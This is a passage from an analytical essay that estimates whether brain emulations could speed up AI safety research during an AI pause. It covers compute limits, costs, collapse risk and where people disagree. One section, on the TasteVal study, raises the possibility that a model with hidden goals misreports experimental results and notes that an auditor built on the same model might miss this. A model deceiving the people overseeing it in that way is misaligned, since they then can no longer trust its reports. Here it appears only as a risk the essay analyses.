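F is effective research effort, K is compute for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The key parameter, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Compute and labour are good substitutes when σ is above 1, while at σ = 0 extra labour is useless without more compute.

Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of compute to staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that emulated researchers could readily substitute for scarce compute. But larger AI models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, σ came out at about zero.

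The next table shows how much this matters. It gives labour a weight of one-third because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the thinking and the same compute |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 170 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times |
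| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0 | No increase |

These gains come before any loss from duplication, which Whitfill and Wu represent by raising F to the power λ.

The data can't show which value is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Companies evidently value experiments highly, but the estimate doesn't show how well they could manage with fewer.

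Other recent work also leaves the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back AI progress, but does not model the effect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

A study of past discoveries is more encouraging. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to the way companies train language models. About half could have been made with eight H100s or fewer, and eight is half the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Nine needed almost no computation, although some of those nine needed many chips to test.

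But the compute used for such discoveries has been rising. If the trend continues, the median for those that need substantial computation will reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling, by 2028. Barnett also counts only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. The discoveries all concern making AI training more effective, whereas alignment researchers want to know whether a method for controlling AI works. They could learn a good deal by studying existing models, which the treaty would leave in use.

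The hardest questions may be about models nobody is allowed to train. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites evidence that several of the most important advances in AI had different benefits at small and large scale. If alignment methods also work differently at different scales, a thousand successful small experiments might not show that a method is safe for a much larger model. Emulations could work on the theory of how results change with scale, but they couldn't fully test it until the pause ended.

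Policy and negotiation depend least on how fast the researchers can think. Emulations could read every submission and draft a treaty overnight, but ministers would still need to read it, consult their allies and win votes at home, and having more drafts to read might even slow them down.

Hanson suggests one task that emulations could do but living officials can't. A short-lived copy could examine secret records, report only a yes or no, and then be erased along with everything else it had seen. This might help two governments inspect each other's chips without revealing trade secrets. Both would have to trust the hardware that ran the copy, and agreeing on that could take a long negotiation.

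### How much speed helps when other work is slow

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain from speeding up only part of a job:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that can be sped up, and s is the factor by which that part speeds up. The shares below are illustrative.

| Kind of work | Share spent thinking | Thinking 5 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Limit |
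|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 95% | 4.2 | 16.8 | 20 |
| Experiments | 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Negotiation | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If half of a ten-year project is spent waiting for experiments, researchers who think five times faster would finish it in six years, and researchers who think a hundred times faster would finish it in just over five. So although emulations probably can't run at a hundred times human speed, this limit matters much less than it first appears.

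Economists find a similar pattern in whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output limited by the rest. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved as fast as they did. The estimate depends on their assumption that tasks can't easily replace one another, and on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses automated each year.

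Amdahl's law is too pessimistic if researchers can reorganise their work. Suppose the emulations on the project that spends half its time on experiments did twice as much thinking and needed only half as many experiments. At five times human speed, they would finish in 45% of the project's original time instead of 60%. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to make similar adjustments, such as running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

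*Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discusses another way around the limit. Its participants thought the main delays in uploading research would come from building equipment, running experiments and working out what was missing from a model. But one of them noted that a difficult step may come up only a few times a week because everything before it is slow. Speeding up the earlier steps could let researchers attempt the difficult one several times a day.

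### Ten emulations on 1% of the stock

One per cent of the mid-2026 stock is 300,000 H100-equivalents. At 20,000 chips each, ten emulations would use 200,000 of them and leave 100,000 for experiments and spares. If the emulations run at human speed 80% of the time, together they complete eight emulation-years per calendar year. The table converts that into work. The last column applies if restarted copies spend a quarter of their time on briefing.

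| | Human timetable | 12-hour days | Restarted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years per year | 8 | 17.5 | 26 |
| Progress relative to one researcher, λ = 0.75 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| Progress relative to one researcher, λ = 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The progress figures may slightly underestimate the restarted copies' progress, because copies that work in shifts can read what the previous shift found instead of duplicating it. However, the figure of 26 researcher-years depends on the work dividing into short tasks. For long projects, 17.5 is more realistic.

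The number of chips per emulation matters at least as much as the timetable. If the operators keep all the synapses, the same stock runs only five to seven emulations and leaves few chips for experiments. With restarted copies, those emulations supply 13 to 18 researcher-years a year. If each emulation needs as much compute as was measured for the Digital Brain, the stock supplies 0.8 to 2 researcher-years.

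In theoretical work, all 26 researcher-years would be useful except where copies duplicated each other's work. For experiments, the 100,000 spare chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, could complete about 1,260 training runs a year of 10^24 FLOP each. That is roughly one run for each week of researcher work, so the treaty's limit on the size of each run would probably restrict this team more than a shortage of chips. The copies would speed up negotiation very little. If nine-tenths of a two-year negotiation were spent waiting for other people, copies working around the clock would shorten it by less than two months.

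## Whether the output would be decisive

Twenty-six researcher-years a year would be a respectable output for a small institute. It would be decisive only if it changed whether the pause ended safely, compared with using the same money, chips and time in other ways. The main alternatives are living researchers and the AI models that remain in use during a pause. The outcome also depends on how long the pause lasts and how much work is needed to end it safely.

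### Compared with hiring people

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder prices computing at $2 per chip-hour, so an emulation on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour, so an hour of an emulation's work at human speed costs 200 times as much as an hour of a person's. At five times human speed, the same amount of work costs 40 times as much.

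The ratio of 200 applies if the emulation works every hour of the year. With more realistic working hours, the gap is wider. The table compares each case, at human speed, with a living researcher at $400,000 a year (2,000 hours at $200 an hour).

| How the emulation works | Researcher-years per year | Cost of each | Ratio to a living researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human timetable | 1 | $350 million | 880 |
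| 12-hour days | 2.2 | $160 million | 400 |
| Restarted copies, a quarter of the time on briefing | 3.3 | $107 million | 270 |
| Every hour worked | 4.4 | $80 million | 200 |

Renting chips has also become more expensive. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of transactions was at $2.74 by mid-October, and the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, one emulation costs about $480 million a year. A pause could raise or lower the price, because a freeze on production would make chips scarcer, while a ban on large training runs would free them for other uses.

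Owning the chips would be cheaper than renting them. At $43,000 each, enough B300s to provide 20,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $344 million, roughly a year's rent, and they could run for several years. But even if owning them cut the cost to a quarter, restarted copies would cost nearly seventy times as much as living researchers. Keeping all the synapses would more than double that cost.

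These emulations would join a small field. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research, although that count omits many academics and Chinese groups. The annual rent for one emulation would pay 880 researchers, more than all the technical researchers counted.

The technical field has been growing by about 21% a year. If that continued through a ten-year pause, living researchers would supply about 16,000 researcher-years. With no growth, they would supply 6,000. The earlier example assumed a ten-year pause, a tenth of the world's chips, and six years spent on building and testing. It gave 83 emulation-years, or 192 if operators replaced failed chips. Restarted copies could turn those into 270 to 630 researcher-years, at most about a tenth of what the living field would supply without growth.

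AI safety lacks experienced people, and money can't buy second copies of the ones it has. Research fellowships in the field are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The organisations that might hire those graduates have too few senior researchers to supervise them. A copy of a senior researcher would already be fully trained and could start supervising straight away.

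This argument is right about the shortage, but to justify running restarted copies, the person copied would still have to be worth about 270 ordinary hires. Even if only one new hire in ten became productive, that person would have to be worth 27 productive hires. There may be a few people like that in some fields, but the programme would have to identify them before scanning them, because the scan is fatal.

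Emulation has a clearer advantage when one mind has to do a long piece of thinking. Suppose a theory would take one person thirty years to work out, and the pause lasts ten. Hiring more people might not help at all. But if building and testing the emulation takes the first six years, it would have to run at 7.5 times human speed to finish in the remaining four, which is above djbinder's ceiling of about five times.

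### Compared with the AI models that remain in use

The 20,000 H100s that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier AI model at once, at 8 to 16 chips each. If future models needed 100 chips each, the number would fall to 200. djbinder also compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo. A model does it for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, or about a million times as much. djbinder concedes that some of these comparisons are not like for like, and the lower cost of a model's memo matters little if its reasoning is poor.

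*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well models do research. It tested whether models could design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, using eight new AI research tasks that included one area close to alignment (making models resist adversarial prompts). The model under test proposed each experiment, and a separate AI coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out and reported the results. Each attempt could use a single H100 for up to 40 hours. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and their best attempt on each task became the standard.

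The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much. An emulation of one of those experts would presumably have done about as well as the expert. Running the emulation on its 20,000 chips would also use 40 chip-hours every seven seconds.

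Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which may make the models look more capable than they are. They also supplied the research problem, so the test doesn't show whether a model can tell which problems matter. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. A pause would stop most of this progress, so how good the permitted models were would depend largely on the date of the agreement.

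Supporters of emulation would say that these results miss the point, because the world would have paused out of distrust of such models. A model with hidden goals could design excellent experiments and misreport what they meant. TasteVal itself shows how hard this is to rule out. After each run, an AI auditor looked for submissions that broke the rules, and it flagged none of Opus 5.5's official ones. But the auditor was based on Opus 5.5, and people confirmed only the cases it flagged.

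Trust in a researcher matters more when the work is harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof whoever wrote it, and other researchers can repeat an experiment. It is much harder to check a judgement, such as whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on a stronger one. Governments would want people they trusted to make that judgement, and they could ask living researchers rather than emulated ones.

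There may be too few living experts to check everything the models produce. Suppose every ten hours of a model's work needs one hour of expert review. Then 1,250 models running around the clock would need about 550 full-time reviewers, nearly the whole technical field. 125 emulations working without a break could do the reviewing instead, but they would cost $44 billion a year, compared with about $220 million for living reviewers. Training more living reviewers would therefore be the better investment unless it took longer than the pause could last.

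It is also unclear how much more trustworthy an emulation would be than a language model. djbinder points out that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and have put much more effort into testing models. This argument is weaker during a pause, because there would be less reason to pause if those methods were good enough. It is harder to answer djbinder's other doubt, that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has faced.

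In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one participant argues that human minds at least tend to go wrong in human ways, which people know how to recognise. That should hold for a faithful emulation, but a faulty one might not fail like a human because, as djbinder warns, errors in its learning rules could push it into states that no living brain can reach. The participants also discussed a cheaper approach, training an AI model to predict brain activity. Thiergart worried that such a model might look human from the outside but work quite differently, and then behave unpredictably in new situations.

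### If the pause might collapse

A pause could end early because a government left it, someone cheated, or the politics changed. In the simplest model, the risk of collapse is the same every year. If that risk is *h*, the chance that the pause lasts long enough to finish work that takes *T* years is

e^(−hT)

Suppose it takes six years to build and test the first emulation, and then ten years of research at human speed to make it safe to end the pause. The work takes 16 years in total. If the emulations did the research five times faster, the research would take two years and the total would fall to eight.

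| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of finishing in 16 years | Chance of finishing in 8 years | Gain from speed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 92% | 7 |
| 5% | 45% | 67% | 22 |
| 10% | 20% | 45% | 25 |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 16 |
| 50% | 0.03% | 2% | 2 |

Speed adds most when the pause has about a 9% risk of collapsing each year, which means it would last eleven or twelve years on average. Speed adds little when the pause is stable, because even slow researchers would probably finish, or when it is very fragile, because it would probably collapse before the first emulation was ready.

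These estimates of the gains are generous because they assume faster thinking speeds up all of the research. If half the research time were spent waiting for experiments, the work would take 12 years instead of eight, and the gain at a yearly risk of 10% would fall from 25 points to 10.

Living researchers, unlike emulations, could start at once. With a yearly risk of 10%, they would have a 37% chance of finishing if they could do the same work in ten years, compared with 20% for emulations at human speed and 30% for fast emulations that spent half their research time waiting.

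In practice, living researchers would work through the first six years. If emulations then did the remaining four years' work five times faster, the chance of finishing would rise from 37% to 51%. For a problem that would take living researchers thirty years, the same speed-up would raise the chance from 5% to 34%. Emulations are therefore more valuable for harder problems, provided the pause lasts long enough to build them. But both examples assume that the emulations could do as much work as the whole living field and do it five times faster. On the earlier estimates, a tenth of the world's chips would not be enough for that.

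djbinder uses the same model to ask whether it is worth spending money on emulation now. If emulations take *T* months to build and funding saves Δ months, the extra chance of having them before the pause collapses is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

where *h* is now the monthly risk. This is largest when *h* is 1/*T*, so that the pause lasts on average as long as the building takes. The gain is then Δ ÷ (e × T), where e is about 2.718. djbinder estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months of a 12-month build, which raises the chance by 0.9 percentage points at best. Allowing for the fact that the timing probably won't be ideal, djbinder lowers this to 0.3 points.

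But without help from advanced AI, building emulations could take decades instead of 12 months, and early funding might save years instead of days. If the build took twenty years and funding saved two of them, the chance of having emulations before a collapse would rise by up to four points. A pause with a 10% yearly risk of collapse would have only a 14% chance of lasting twenty years.

Assuming a constant risk is also crude. Enforcement may become harder as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, which would make the later years riskier and speed more valuable. The emulations' progress could lower the risk if it gave governments a reason to keep waiting.

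### If nobody knows how much work is needed

No one knows how many researcher-years it would take to make advanced AI safe, so the next table uses three guesses and shows how long each source of research would take to supply each amount. The detailed emulations use 20,000 chips each. All the emulations run at human speed for 80% of the time and restart as rested copies. The calculations assume that no work is duplicated and that operators replace failed chips.

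| Source of research | Researcher-years per year | 1,000 needed | 100,000 needed | 10 million needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten emulations on 1% of the world's chips | 26 | 38 years | 3,800 years | 380,000 years |
| Emulations on 10% | 390 | 2.6 years | 260 years | 26,000 years |
| Emulations on all of them | 3,900 | 3 months | 26 years | 2,600 years |
| Technical safety field, 2025 size | 600 | 1.7 years | 170 years | 17,000 years |
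| The same field, ten times larger | 6,000 | 2 months | 17 years | 1,700 years |
| Compressed emulations on 10%, low estimate | 260,000 | 1–2 days | 5 months | 38 years |

If the problem needs 1,000 researcher-years, the existing field could do the work in less than two years, probably before anyone had built an emulation. If it needs 10 million, only compressed emulations, which nobody knows how to make, could do it within a human lifetime.

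Detailed emulations are most likely to matter if the problem takes around 100,000 researcher-years to solve. Even then, they would need all the world's AI chips for 26 years, at a rent of more than $500 billion a year. A field of 6,000 living researchers would finish sooner, for about $2.4 billion a year. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the whole stock would supply only about 37,000 researcher-years, however long the pause lasted.

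Researcher-years may be the wrong measure, however. If the main obstacle is one missing idea, who works on it matters more than how many years they spend. An emulation programme that copied the right person could be decisive with far less compute, but there is no way to estimate the chance of that from the number of chips.

### Where people disagree

djbinder concludes that emulation is unlikely to matter and that most early funding for it would be poor value. Even djbinder's best case, a global moratorium, is a long shot. djbinder gives a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that nothing cheaper could, and a 10% chance that a moratorium would be politically possible if so, for a combined chance of 1%. If having emulations in time lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by ten percentage points in that case, the expected benefit of spending $100 million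 is

0.3% × 1% × 10% = 0.0003%

or 0.0003 percentage points less risk. djbinder thinks that a smaller investment of about $10 million might still be worthwhile. In a world that had already agreed a pause, the second 10% would no longer apply, and the same calculation would give a result ten times higher.

djbinder also rejects two other uses for emulations. Some people hope to start with an emulated person and gradually make them more intelligent, to get a superintelligence with human values. djbinder replies that small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, so a change that large would be very hard to control. Another idea is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. djbinder thinks researchers could learn most of the same things from interviews, experiments with living people, and language models, without killing anyone.

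Supporters are more hopeful about trust but often agree that time is short. *Digital people could make AI safer* concedes that there is only a small chance of having digital people before advanced AI, but suggests that the neuroscience could be useful sooner, for example through better connections between brains and computers. In its profile *Whole brain emulation*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says that work on emulation could be extremely valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other kinds of AI, if that work makes emulation much more likely to come first. But it isn't sure that speeding up emulation would be good overall. Emulations might keep human motives, but humans can be selfish and cruel, and the world might still face more powerful AI afterwards, which would mean two dangerous transitions instead of one.

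Others would keep AI paused until philosophers understood how to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad, and only then build an AI to help with alignment. They worry that emulations would be people with vast power and mistaken values, who could do terrible things. They would accept carefully chosen emulations as a second-best option, though a frightening one. Their preferred plan needs a pause of several decades. A pause would have even odds of lasting fifty years if its yearly risk of collapse were about 1.4%. If the risk were that low, the speed of emulations would matter much less than their judgement.

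Supporters of earlier emulation reply that such a long pause is unrealistic, and that emulated people could settle the philosophical questions after the immediate danger had passed. The two sides disagree partly about whether it would be worse to let the pause collapse or to give power to people who are not ready for it.

The most serious objection is that emulation research could itself help people build dangerous AI. Long before anyone could emulate a whole person, researchers would understand how parts of the brain learn and reason, and AI developers could copy those methods. On this view, the research does harm until it is almost finished, and only then becomes useful. Filling gaps in the brain model with machine learning would add to the danger, because the result could be capable but no longer reliably human. Some people who share the concern make an exception for mapping the brain's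 wiring, which they think reveals less about how the brain learns.

djbinder expects the effect to be small. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI, and djbinder estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. But that is an average based on past experience, when neuroscience was nowhere near a working emulation. A programme that was close to success would know much more about how the brain learns.

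A leak would be especially dangerous during a pause that relied on compute limits. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in its first twenty years. That is below the draft treaty's ceiling for a training run, and the largest unmonitored cluster could do it in about fifteen months at its full 16-bit speed. Someone who found a method that learned as efficiently as a person does might therefore be able to build human-level AI despite the limits on chips.

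Even a moderate increase in risk could cancel out the benefit of faster research. At a yearly risk of 5%, living researchers who needed ten years would have a 61% chance of finishing. Emulations that finished in eight years would raise that to 67%, but if the programme also increased the yearly risk to 8%, the chance would fall to 53%.
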